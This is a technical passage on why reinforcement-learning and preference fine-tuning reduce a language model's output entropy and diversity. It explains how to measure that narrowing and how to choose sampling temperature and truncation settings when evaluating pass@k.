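Raising token $k$'s logit therefore lowers entropy if $p_k$ is above $e^{-H}$ and increases it if $p_k is below. Since $e^H$ is the effective number of equally likely tokens, this threshold is the probability each of them would have. For the spread-out distribution used earlier (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1), the threshold is 0.28, so raising the logit of either of the two most likely tokens lowers entropy, and raising either of the others increases it. For the concentrated distribution (0.97 and three times 0.01), the threshold is 0.85, so entropy falls only when the logit of the top token rises,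 and the model draws that token 97% of the time.

A GRPO update also shifts the logits of tokens that weren't sampled, which moves the threshold. Wang and colleagues show that if every token had the same advantage, the effects of the possible draws would average to zero, at least for small updates. For entropy to collapse, likely tokens must therefore tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones, since being sampled more often is not enough.

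Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this condition as a covariance:

$$\Delta H \approx -\text{Cov}\left(\ln p_v, \Delta z_v\right)$$

Here $\Delta z_v$ is the change in the logit of token $v$, and the covariance weights each token by its probability. With policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, the logit change follows the advantage. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which would explain a steady fall in entropy. One would expect a positive covariance if the model already gives correct responses higher probabilities than incorrect ones, as the mathematics model in Jin and colleagues' experiments generally did before RLVR.

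Later tests support the account. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained models of two sizes with six RLVR methods and compared successive checkpoints. The covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 95.5% of cases, excluding those where training had failed. They tested only the direction of the change and used one random seed per run.

Jin and colleagues intervened more directly by discarding part of the training signal. Average token entropy ended at 0.015 nats when they kept only tokens with zero or positive advantage, and at 0.88 nats when they kept only those with zero or negative advantage. Average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was almost the same in both runs (42.3% and 42.7%), but average pass@64 was 67.7% in the first and 73.5% in the second. Penalizing wrong answers evidently taught the model about as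 much mathematics as rewarding right ones, while preserving more variety in its answers. On coding and instruction following, which the training data did not cover, the second run had the lower pass@64.

Researchers agree less on which tokens matter most. Cui and colleagues trace the fall in entropy to a small number of tokens with very high covariance. In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute it to tokens in correct answers that the model has already mastered, meaning those with a probability of at least 0.99. In three models, entropy fell during ordinary training but rose when they excluded these tokens. Training on one such token has little effect because its probability can barely rise, but a long response contains a great many of them. Removing any large cause of the decline could make entropy rise, so the experiment doesn't show which cause is the largest.

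Clipping also contributes to the narrowing. To keep training stable, GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set percentage, usually 20%, since the model generated the batch. A token with probability 0.01 can therefore rise only to about 0.012 before clipping stops it, while one at 0.9 can reach 1. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28%, average entropy ended at 0.54 nats instead of 0.018. They also found that entropy fell further with more updates per batch and with fewer or less varied training problems.

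### Whether accuracy has to cost entropy

Cui and colleagues fitted an equation to the relation between entropy and benchmark performance $R$ during training:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and data. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of $b - a$ at zero entropy. Both changes occur mostly early in training. In the experiments of Cui and colleagues on eleven open models, entropy fell by 73% and performance made 76% of its eventual gain in the first 200 training steps, about a twelfth of the total.

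Accuracy can rise without a loss of entropy, so this equation is not a general law. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an equation of the same form, but only approximately, for a particular learning-rate schedule and a final model that gets every question right. Cui and colleagues used no mechanism to keep entropy from falling in their experiments. Jin and colleagues added one that kept entropy near its starting value, and accuracy on a competition benchmark still rose, ending higher than in the run where entropy collapsed.

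Yu and colleagues also found no consistent ranking, as methods that kept more entropy sometimes did better and sometimes worse. One of their six methods drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the larger model trained with it still solved 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems with greedy decoding. The equation describes a typical training run in which nothing maintains entropy.

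### What a KL penalty would preserve

Many reinforcement learning methods include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting distribution over responses, $\pi$ is the new one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, the best possible distribution has a closed form:

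$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we call this distribution $\pi^*$, the objective equals $\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose the starting model gives one correct answer with probability 0.30, another correct answer with probability 0.01, and wrong answers the remaining 0.69 of the time. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the weight of both correct answers by $e^{10}$, about 22,000:

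| Outcome | Starting probability | Weight before rescaling | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct answer | 0.30 | 6,608 | 0.968 |
| Rare correct answer | 0.01 | 220 | 0.032 |
| Wrong answers | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.0001 |

If the wrong answers count as one outcome, entropy falls from 0.66 to 0.14 nats. The common correct answer is still 30 times as likely as the rare one, so entropy falls only because a sampled answer is now almost certain to be correct. On a harder task with a starting success rate of 0.001, the same calculation gives a success rate of 0.957. The exact optimum would raise pass@k on every task that the starting model can solve at all.

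If a trained model does worse than its base model over many attempts, training cannot have ended at this optimum. This can happen in several ways.

Weak regularisation is one reason fine-tuning narrows the output distribution. Cui and colleagues set the KL coefficient $\beta$ to zero, as do many recent RLVR recipes. Every distribution that puts all its probability on correct answers then has the same expected reward, whether it spreads that probability evenly or puts it all on one answer, so the result depends on the path that training takes. Ordinary policy-gradient updates favour the more common answer, because they change an answer's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage.

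A toy version of the example has one logit for each of the three outcomes and no penalty. At first, the logit of the common answer rises 30 times as fast as that of the rare one. When the model reaches 99% accuracy, the common answer is about 430 times as likely as the rare one, whose probability has dropped from 0.01 to about 0.002. This happens even if training uses exact averages, with no sampling noise.

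Finite sampling makes the narrowing worse. With groups of eight samples, the rare answer appears in fewer than 8% of groups. In the other groups, training cannot reinforce it, and any probability that the common answer gains comes partly from the rare one.

The model also never solves some tasks during training. If all eight responses to a task fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. Updates from other tasks still change the network, however, and may lower the model's small chance of solving this one.

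### Preference training

The same closed form applies to RLHF, with the reward model's score as $r(y)$, and DPO aims at the same optimum. The scores are usually graded, so the optimum can favour one good reply over another. If two good replies start out equally likely and score 1.0 and 0.8, at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimum makes the first $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the second. Their shares go from 50% each to 88% and 12%. Even perfect optimisation therefore narrows the distribution over acceptable replies, and a slight but consistent preference for one style can make the others rare.

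*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained with SFT alone, but gave much less varied outputs. Later work, such as that of Karouzos and colleagues, has found similar losses with other training methods. The RLVR results above, for example, come from training without human preferences.

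### Too much SFT before RLVR

Developers often start RLVR from the SFT checkpoint with the best pass@1. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* tests whether this is a good choice. The study trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model on 5,000 problems for 1.0 to 5.8 epochs. Five checkpoints then went through the same 400 steps of GRPO, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. The whole procedure ran with three random seeds. Evaluation during RLVR used 40 programming problems with 20 samples each.

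| SFT epochs | pass@1 before RLVR | Best pass@10 during RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 was the worst starting point. With one of the seeds, its pass@10 fell from 0.527 at step 50 to 0.176 at step 200, then partly recovered to 0.331 by step 400. Its token entropy fell from 0.013 to 0.005 nats between steps 50 and 200. Each entropy value is the lowest among five prompts, measured at the first token of the response, so it isn't comparable with averages over whole responses.

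The study's explanation is that GRPO runs out of signal. A group teaches the model nothing if all eight responses pass or all eight fail, which for a task with success rate $p$ happens with probability $(1-p)^8 + p^8$. When $p$ is small, the second term is negligible. Half of all groups then contain no success when $(1-p)^8 = 1/2$, which gives a threshold of

$$p^*(8) = 1 - 2^{-1/8} = 0.083$$

Below this rate, most groups carry no signal. The most heavily trained checkpoint had a pass@1 of 0.085 at step 50 and 0.020 at step 200. At the lower rate, 85% of groups would carry no signal. This estimate is for tasks of equal difficulty, and the share would be higher if success rates varied between tasks but had the same average.

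The threshold explains why a model below it struggles to recover, but not why the model dropped that far. This checkpoint's pass@1 was 0.187 before RLVR, so it lost more than half of its success rate while still above the threshold. The success rates were also measured on the evaluation problems, so the share of useless groups may have been different on the training problems.

The role of entropy is less certain than the study's title suggests. Entropy before RLVR correlated with the later result (rank correlation 0.69), but the length of SFT could have caused both. The 3.8-epoch checkpoint had higher average entropy than the 2.9-epoch one and still did worse. Extra entropy is also of little use if it goes to tokens that don't lead to correct answers. Label smoothing, which spreads a little probability evenly over the whole vocabulary during SFT, raised pass@1 before RLVR to 0.600, but the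 best pass@10 during RLVR was only 0.214.

The size of the effect also depends on the evaluation. With 128 samples per problem, pass@10 after RLVR was 0.597 for the least trained checkpoint and 0.553 for the most trained one, a much smaller gap. Before RLVR, the most trained checkpoint had the higher pass@10, at 0.700 against 0.663, despite its lower entropy.

A second coding model, with 6.7 billion parameters, showed no reversal. Its pass@1 before RLVR was between 0.351 and 0.413, more than four times the threshold, and all its checkpoints ended with a pass@10 between 0.84 and 0.89. This fits the threshold explanation, but two models that differ in size and family are weak evidence for it.

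### Choosing measures of diversity

To measure how far fine-tuning has narrowed a model's output distribution, an evaluator should compare the model with its base model using the same prompts, number of samples and decoding settings. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation shows the distribution the model has learned. A second run at the settings used in practice shows how much of that distribution users see. Some prompts should be unlike the training data, because Jin and colleagues found that RLVR lowered entropy less on those.

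The sample sizes below follow published studies. Yu and colleagues used a fixed set of 200 prompts, Wu and colleagues used 32 responses per question, and Lee and colleagues used 16 correct solutions per problem.

| Measure | What to collect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Next-token probabilities at every step, for a few responses to each of 100–200 prompts | Whether different wording leads to different answers |
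| Top-k mass | The same, but only for the k most likely tokens | How probability divides within the top k |
| Number of distinct answers | At least 32 responses per prompt | How often each answer occurs, and most rare answers |
| Answer entropy | The same responses | Different routes to the same answer |
| Clusters of meaning or strategy | At least 16 correct responses per problem from each model | Problems that either model rarely solves |

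The margin of error comes from resampling whole prompts, as for pass@k. Thousands of tokens from one response are not thousands of independent observations.

### Token entropy and top-k mass

Anyone with access to the model's logits can estimate token entropy from a few responses, because each response supplies hundreds or thousands of positions. The evaluator should say which positions the average covers.

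Many APIs return probabilities only for the most likely tokens, which isn't enough to compute exact entropy. If the top 20 tokens hold 0.99 of the probability in a vocabulary of 100,000, the remaining 0.01 adds between 0.05 and 0.16 nats, depending on how it is spread. Since typical averages are only a few tenths of a nat, this uncertainty can hide a collapse. Top-k mass needs only the top k probabilities, but it doesn't show how probability is divided among those tokens. For example, two tokens at 0.49 each have the same top-2 mass as one at 0.97 and one at 0.01. Reporting top-1 mass as well distinguishes the two cases.

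Token entropy can also mislead when response lengths differ. The entropy of a whole response is the expected sum of its token entropies, so a model that writes shorter responses can have higher entropy per token but lower entropy per response. In Wu and colleagues' data, the small reasoning model ProRL averaged 0.52 nats per token over about 6,500 tokens, while its starting model averaged 0.44 over about 10,400. Multiplying gives very roughly 3,400 nats per response for ProRL and 4,600 for its starting model, so by this measure ProRL had narrowed even though its token entropy had risen.

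### Answers

Before computing answer entropy, the evaluator should merge equivalent forms of an answer, such as 0.5 and 1/2. The full comparison by Wu and colleagues, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, shows how poorly token entropy predicts the result:

| Model after RLVR | Token entropy, before → after | Answer entropy, before → after | Single-attempt accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
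| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |
| AceReason-7B | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 69.2% → 75.2% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 69.2% → 74.7% |
| AceReason-14B | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 75.4% → 79.6% |

Answer entropy fell in every case, while token entropy rose in two and fell in three. The two 7-billion-parameter models started from the same model, but Skywork, which had lower token entropy than the other, had higher answer entropy. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer or more elaborate reasoning might create more places for the wording to vary without leading to different conclusions. That could explain the result for DAPO-32B, whose responses more than tripled in length, but ProRL's responses became shorter.

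Answer entropy can fall because a model has become more accurate, since most of these problems have one correct answer. Suppose a model is right half the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers. Its answer entropy is 1.84 nats. If it becomes right 80% of the time and its errors stay just as varied, its answer entropy falls to 0.96 nats. Some of the fall in the table must come from improved accuracy.

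An answer with probability 0.01 appears among 32 responses only 28% of the time, so comparing the number of distinct answers means little unless both models have the same number of samples. Entropy estimated from observed answer frequencies is too low on average, by roughly $(m-1)/(2n)$ nats for $m$ possible answers and $n$ samples, or about 0.14 nats for ten answers and 32 samples. The error is usually larger for the base model because it has more possible answers, so the narrowing looks smaller than it is.

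### Separating right from wrong, and counting strategies

Yu and colleagues split the entropy of complete responses by outcome. If $p$ is the success rate on a prompt, then

$$H = H_{\text{outcome}} + p\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

The first term measures uncertainty about whether the response will be correct, and the other two measure the variety among correct responses and among wrong ones. In the KL example above, only the first term fell.

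Average token entropy splits in a similar way, but without the first term. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, wrong responses had higher token entropy than correct ones in all twelve trained models. The two groups come from different mixes of questions, so they repeated the comparison on questions with at least eight responses of each kind. The difference remained clear in ten of the twelve models. A model that makes fewer mistakes will therefore tend to have lower average token entropy, even if its correct responses are as varied as ever. Reporting the average separately for correct and wrong responses avoids this confusion and requires no extra work.

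Correct responses may use different strategies or just word the same strategy differently. To separate the two, the evaluator discards responses that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning and groups the rest by method. For open-ended text, a second model can instead group responses by meaning, for example by judging whether each of two responses implies the other. A person should check a sample of the groupings.

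The effective number of strategies is $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy, in nats, of the distribution of solutions across strategies. If 16 correct solutions from the base model split 8, 4, 2 and 2 among four strategies, the effective number is 3.4. If the fine-tuned model's 16 split 14, 1 and 1, it is 1.6, or 47% of the base model's. A plain count of strategies would show only a drop from four to three.

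Every trained model for which Yu and colleagues could report this measure had lost some variety. Models that kept more strategies also tended to solve more problems over many attempts, though Yu and colleagues describe this link as exploratory. The measure also leaves out the problems that matter most at large k, because a task with a success rate of 0.01 needs about 1,600 samples to yield 16 correct solutions. For those tasks, an evaluator has to compare the two models' success rates directly.

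## Choosing temperature and truncation

A temperature that works well for one attempt is often too low for a hundred attempts. A truncation rule that hardly affects a base model can prevent its fine-tuned version from producing a correct answer.

### One right answer among three

Suppose a base model has three possible answers to a question and usually gives a wrong one. Fine-tuning then makes that wrong answer even more likely:

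| Answer | Base, T = 1 | Fine-tuned, T = 1 | Base, T = 2 | Fine-tuned, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wrong answer | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.703 | 0.962 |
| Right answer | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.222 | 0.029 |
| Other wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.074 | 0.010 |

For simplicity, the table applies temperature to whole answers. It raises each answer's probability to the power $1/T$, which is a square root when $T = 2$, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

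At $T = 1$, fine-tuning cuts the success rate to a hundredth of the base model's, and pass@100 falls from above 0.999 to 0.09. Raising the temperature to $T = 2$ brings the fine-tuned model's pass@100 up to 0.95. An evaluator who tried only $T = 1$ would probably conclude that the model could no longer find the answer.

Top-p truncation at 0.95 can remove the right answer entirely. In the base model at $T = 1$, the usual wrong answer has less than 0.95 of the probability, so top-p also keeps the right answer. In the fine-tuned model, the usual wrong answer has more than 0.95, so top-p drops everything else. The success rate is then exactly zero, and so is pass@k for every k. Doubling the temperature doesn't help, because the wrong answer still has 0.962 of the probability. Top-p keeps the right answer only above a temperature of about 2.16.

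This assumes that the software applies temperature before truncation. If it truncates first, top-p works on the probabilities at $T = 1$, and no temperature can restore the right answer once top-p has removed it.

At low temperatures, it is safer to truncate before applying temperature. At $T = 0.5$, the base model's probabilities are 0.990, 0.0099 and 0.0001. Applying temperature first makes top-p drop the right answer, so pass@100 is 0. Truncating first keeps the right answer at a probability of 0.0099, so pass@100 is 0.63. The same model and settings can therefore produce either score, depending on the order the software uses, which evaluators rarely report.

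Min-p behaves much like top-p here. At a setting of 0.05, it keeps the right answer in the base model but drops it in the fine-tuned one until the temperature reaches about 2.34. Top-k with k = 2 keeps the right answer in both models at any temperature, whether truncation comes before or after temperature scaling, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens. Fine-tuning can change that ranking, though, so top-k won't always keep the right answer.

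### Truncation as a ceiling on pass@k

Real samplers apply temperature and truncation to each token. A model can produce a correct solution only if truncation keeps every token in it. If truncation cuts off every correct solution for 15% of a benchmark's tasks, pass@k cannot exceed 0.85 at any k. The measured curve flattens just as it would if the model could not solve those tasks.

With top-p and min-p, the ceiling also depends on how concentrated the model's distribution is. The same setting usually keeps fewer tokens in a collapsed model than in its base model, so the sampler may cause part of an apparent loss of ability.

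Truncation can also help by removing unlikely errors, a benefit the three-answer example doesn't show. For example, a model might write a 500-token solution in which every step has a 0.999 probability of the right token and a 0.001 probability of a fatal error. At $T = 1$, it completes the solution 61% of the time. At $T = 2$, the chance of an error rises to 0.031 per step, and the model succeeds about twice in ten million attempts. Top-p at 0.95 would remove the error at every step and make success certain.

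Truncation therefore helps when the right token is likely, but makes success impossible when it isn't. This often suits a product that gives each user one answer. But for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can solve a task at all, the rare successes matter most, and truncation may remove them. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) switched off top-k and top-p in *Entropy Regularization* because they were studying how much probability models give to incorrect outputs, and truncation would have discarded part of that probability.

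An evaluator with access to the model's logits can test whether truncation puts a ceiling on pass@k. The evaluator feeds the model a known correct solution one token at a time and checks whether the truncation rule would keep each token. If the rule keeps them all, the success rate is above zero. If it drops any, the model cannot produce that solution, although it may still produce another correct one.

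### Why the best temperature often rises with k

For a single task, the best temperature is the same for every k, because pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$, which is highest at whatever temperature gives the highest $p$. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum et al., 2025) makes this point and reports that harder problems tended to have higher best temperatures in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The best temperature for a whole benchmark can shift with k only because tasks respond differently to temperature.

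Slocum and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature may improve pass@k because it increases the variance of success rates across problems. Jeong points out that increasing this variance without changing the average success rate lowers pass@k. This is why the polarised model described earlier did so much worse than the even one.

Jeong explains the shift with a model of two equally large groups of tasks. Raising the temperature $t$ from 0 to 1 makes the easy tasks harder and the hard tasks easier:

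$$p_{\text{easy}} = 0.60 - 0.30t \qquad p_{\text{hard}} = 0.25 + 0.15t$$

(The scale is schematic. At a real temperature of zero, every success rate would be 0 or 1.)

With one attempt, the best choice is $t = 0$, because raising $t$ lowers the success rate on easy tasks by twice as much as it raises the rate on hard ones. With ten attempts, the easy tasks have little room to improve. At $t = 0$, all ten attempts fail about 0.01% of the time on easy tasks, compared with 5.6% on hard tasks. Raising $t$ above 0 then helps overall, because the chance of at least one success rises more on the hard tasks than it falls on the easy ones.

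| k | Best t | pass@k at t = 0 | pass@k at best t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.757 | 0.766 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.876 | 0.905 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.972 | 0.990 |

As k grows further, the best $t$ approaches 0.78, where both groups have the same success rate. At very large k, almost all failures come from the group with the lower success rate, so the best $t$ is the one that makes the lower rate as high as possible.

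The same reasoning applies to any mixture of tasks. A small change in temperature changes pass@k by the average over tasks of

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\frac{dp}{dT}$$

At k = 1, the factor multiplying $dp/dT$ is 1 for every task. At k = 100, it is about 37 for a task with $p = 0.01$ and practically zero for one with $p = 0.5$. A given percentage change in $p$ affects pass@k most for tasks with $p = 1/k$.

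Jeong proves that the best temperature cannot fall as k rises if two conditions hold. Pass@k must have a single peak as temperature varies, and raising the temperature must always have a larger proportional benefit, or a smaller proportional cost, for tasks with lower success rates. The second condition is plausible when hard tasks are those whose correct answers the model finds unlikely. For temperature applied to whole answers,

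$$\frac{d\ln p}{dT} = \frac{\bar{s} - \bar{s}_{\text{correct}}}{T^2}$$

Here $s$ is the log probability of an answer at $T = 1$. The two averages, over all answers and over correct ones, weight each answer by its probability at the current temperature. The further the average for correct answers is below the average for all answers, the more a higher temperature helps. In the three-answer example, raising $T$ from 1 to 1.01 increases the probability of the right answer by about 2% in the base model and 7% in the fine-tuned one.

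The conditions don't always hold, and the best temperature can also fall with more attempts. In Jeong's counterexample, a fifth of the tasks have success rate $0.7 - 0.6t$ and the rest have $0.2 + 0.6t$. With one attempt, the best choice is $t = 1$, which favours the larger group. But the smaller group then has a success rate of only 0.1 and accounts for most of the failures once the model has several attempts. The best $t$ is 0.97 for two attempts and 0.72 for three, and it approaches 0.42 as $k$ grows.

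Jeong tested none of this on real models, but reports that the best temperature rises with k go back to Codex in 2021. One Codex model did best at a temperature of about 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Later work often repeats these values, but they come from one early code model and are not a sensible default for current models.

### Measured success rates from low to high temperature

Orly and colleagues provide much more detailed evidence. They tested four models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on programming problems (LiveCodeBench), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs (Hi-ToM). For each question, they typically drew 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, ranging from 0.075 to 4.2. They drew around 10,000 samples per temperature for some hard programming questions, and 750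 for one model on the mathematics.

Orly and colleagues found two typical patterns. Either greedy decoding solved the question and the success rate fell steadily as the temperature rose, or greedy decoding failed and the success rate rose to a peak before falling. At very high temperatures, the output was close to random and almost always wrong. The single peak is partly an assumption, since the smoothing method allowed only one peak per question, but they report that very few questions departed noticeably from this shape.

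Their results for Mistral 7B on programming show how much the choice of temperature matters:

| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.178 | 0.266 | 0.349 |
| 0.3 | 0.186 | 0.380 | 0.608 |
| 0.6 | 0.177 | 0.457 | 0.771 |
| 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.474 | 0.822 |
| 1.2 | 0.112 | 0.420 | 0.781 |
| 1.5 | 0.052 | 0.273 | 0.585 |

The temperature with the best pass@1 scores more than 0.2 below the best pass@256 at k = 256. Pass@256 varies little near its peak, staying between 0.80 and 0.83 at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.1. These scores cover only questions that the model solved at least once in a thousand attempts at some temperature, so they are higher than scores on the full benchmark would be.

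The best temperature varied greatly between models and kinds of task. The table gives the best single temperature for one attempt and for 1,024:

| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 1.2 | 1.13 → 1.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 → 1.0 | 0.2 → 0.7 | 1.43 → 1.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 0.9 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 3.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 → 0.7 | 0.2 → 1.0 | 1.05 → 1.58 |

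It rose in ten of the twelve cases and stayed the same in two. Small differences in the table mean little, because Orly and colleagues chose and scored each temperature on the same questions. For Qwen3-8B on programming, for example, pass@1 is 0.585 at temperature 0.1 and 0.573 at 1.0.

The results on beliefs need more caution. Orly and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly less than 30% of the time at its best temperature. Large values of k are informative only when lucky guesses are rare, but each question has 15 options, so picking one at random would give a pass@16 of 0.67 and a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. A high temperature may do well on such a test because it makes the model guess more evenly, which is little evidence of its ability to reason.

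### Mixing temperatures

If different questions need different temperatures, it seems natural to divide the attempts among several. For a single question, the probability that every attempt fails is the product of the failure probabilities at the temperatures used:

$$(1-p(T_1))(1-p(T_2))\cdots(1-p(T_k))$$

Orly and colleagues calculated how to divide attempts among temperatures to minimise the average of this product over questions. For at least some values of k, the best mixture had a pass rate about 10% higher than that of any single temperature used for every k. Most of this advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature separately for each k.

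On the programming problems, they also chose the settings for each problem using only the other problems. With settings chosen this way, the mixture's pass@k for k up to 512 was at most 0.01 higher than that of the best single temperature, and sometimes slightly lower.

Splitting attempts between two temperatures can do worse than using a single one, because each question gets fewer attempts at the temperature that suits it. Suppose two questions each have a success rate of 0.02 at their own best temperature and practically zero at the other's. If 100 attempts per question are split evenly, each question gets 50 at its best temperature and is solved with probability 0.64. If an intermediate temperature gives both questions a success rate of 0.012, using it for all 100 attempts raises that probability to 0.70. If it gives them a rate of only 0.005, the probability is 0.39 and splitting is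 better. For small success rates, an even split is better only if each question's success rate at its best temperature is more than twice its rate at the intermediate one.

A single compromise temperature was usually good enough for questions of similar difficulty. Orly and colleagues counted a temperature as efficient for a question if it gave at least half the success rate of the best temperature. The range of efficient temperatures narrowed slowly as questions got harder, by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in the number of attempts needed.

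The other reason is that the best temperature depends mainly on questions with success rates around $1/k$. At any reasonable temperature, the model solves much easier questions and fails much harder ones, so a single temperature tuned to $k$ only has to suit questions within a limited range of difficulty.

The tasks used for tuning needn't match the difficulty of the final test exactly. Orly and colleagues gave the questions random weights thousands of times, chose the best temperature under each set of weights, and then scored that temperature with all questions weighted equally. For moderate changes in the weights, 99% of the chosen temperatures scored within 10% of the best score. The choice was less reliable with only four attempts. Under the most extreme weights, 44% of the temperatures chosen for Qwen3-0.6B on programming fell more than 10% below the best score.

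The experiment varied the difficulty of the tasks but not their type. Qwen3-8B's best temperature for 256 attempts was 3.0 on the belief questions, but using that temperature for programming would lower pass@256 from 0.93 to 0.67.

Spreading attempts evenly over a range of temperatures is a reasonable fallback when there are no suitable tasks for tuning. With 1,024 attempts, the best single temperature beat an even spread by at most 9% in all twelve cases. With one attempt, the best single temperature was sometimes more than twice as good, because an even spread includes temperatures at which the model hardly ever succeeds.

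The standard pass@k estimator doesn't apply directly to a mixture, because the attempts no longer share one success rate. If a mixture uses $k_j$ attempts at temperature $j$, and $c_j$ of the $n_j$ samples at that temperature passed, an unbiased estimate for one task is

$$1 - \prod_j \frac{\binom{n_j - c_j}{k_j}}{\binom{n_j}{k_j}}$$

Each fraction estimates the probability of failing every attempt at one temperature. The fractions can be multiplied because the samples at different temperatures are independent.

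### Equal temperature does not mean equal randomness

Comparing a base model and a fine-tuned one at the same temperature can be unfair because one may be much more random than the other. In the simplest case, fine-tuning doubles every logit and changes nothing else. Sampling the fine-tuned model at $T = 0.8$ then gives the same distribution as sampling the base model at $T = 0.4$, so the fine-tuned model's effective temperature on the base model's scale is 0.4.

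Dhanakshirur and colleagues ran into this problem when they added a penalty to SFT that deliberately lowers token entropy. They compared models trained with and without the penalty, once with greedy decoding and once with sampling at $T = 0.8$. The figures are single-attempt success rates at the best penalty strength for each test:

| Test | Greedy, without → with penalty | T = 0.8, without → with penalty |
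|---|---|---|
| School word problems, 1.5B model | 49.1% → 58.2% | 38.3% → 57.3% |
| Programming, 1.5B model | 52.7% → 57.1% | 42.2% → 52.4% |
| Competition mathematics, 7B model | 42.0% → 47.2% | 37.0% → 46.8% |

The gains were about twice as large with sampling as with greedy decoding. Dhanakshirur and colleagues expected this, because the penalty should take probability away from wrong outputs, and that hardly affects greedy decoding. They also acknowledge that the penalty sharpens the distribution, much as lowering the temperature does.

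Their figures suggest that this second effect is large. Switching the model trained without the penalty from $T = 0.8$ to greedy decoding raises its score on the word problems by 10.9 points, more than half of the 19-point gain from the penalty. On programming, the same switch adds 10.5 points, slightly more than the penalty does. Much of the gain under sampling was therefore available without changing the training.

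Greedy decoding avoids the problem because temperature doesn't change which token is most likely, so the gains in the greedy columns must come from something other than a lower effective temperature. But greedy decoding is useless for pass@k because every attempt would be the same. An evaluator who needs many different attempts can compare the models at equal entropy.

In the three-answer example, the base model's answer entropy at $T = 1$ is 0.36 nats and the fine-tuned model's is 0.008. Raising the fine-tuned model's temperature to about 2.62 brings its entropy to 0.36 nats.

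| Model | Temperature | Answer entropy (nats) | Probability of right answer | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0.36 | 0.090 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 0.008 | 0.0009 | 0.009 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.62 | 0.36 | 0.063 | 0.48 |

Most of the difference at equal temperature came from the fine-tuned model being sharper. The remaining gap, between 0.61 and 0.48, shows that fine-tuning did more than rescale the logits. It made the usual wrong answer more likely but left the odds of the correct answer against the other wrong answer at 9 to 1. Matching the entropy requires a higher temperature, which flattens those odds to about 2.3 to 1 and gives the other wrong answer a larger share of the remaining probability.

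The evaluator can match average token entropy, calculated after applying the temperature. Saved logits give a first estimate of the right temperature, but changing the temperature also changes the text the model writes, which changes the probabilities of later tokens. The evaluator should then generate new samples at the estimated temperature and measure the entropy again. Equal token entropy doesn't guarantee equal answer entropy, as with the RLVR models in the previous section, so both are worth reporting.

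### A procedure for choosing the settings

To find out whether a model can solve a set of tasks, an evaluator can choose the settings as follows:

1. Decide on k, then set aside some tasks of the same kind as the final test. They should include tasks with success rates near $1/k$, since these determine the best temperature.
2. Switch truncation off. This usually means setting top-p to 1 and min-p to 0 and disabling top-k.
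3. Estimate pass@k on the set-aside tasks at a range of temperatures, such as 0.2 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2, plus 1.0 if the steps miss it. If the best result is at either end of the range, extend the range.
4. Repeat the search for every model in the comparison, then run each one on the remaining tasks at its own best temperature for that k.
5. As a second comparison, match the models' entropies.

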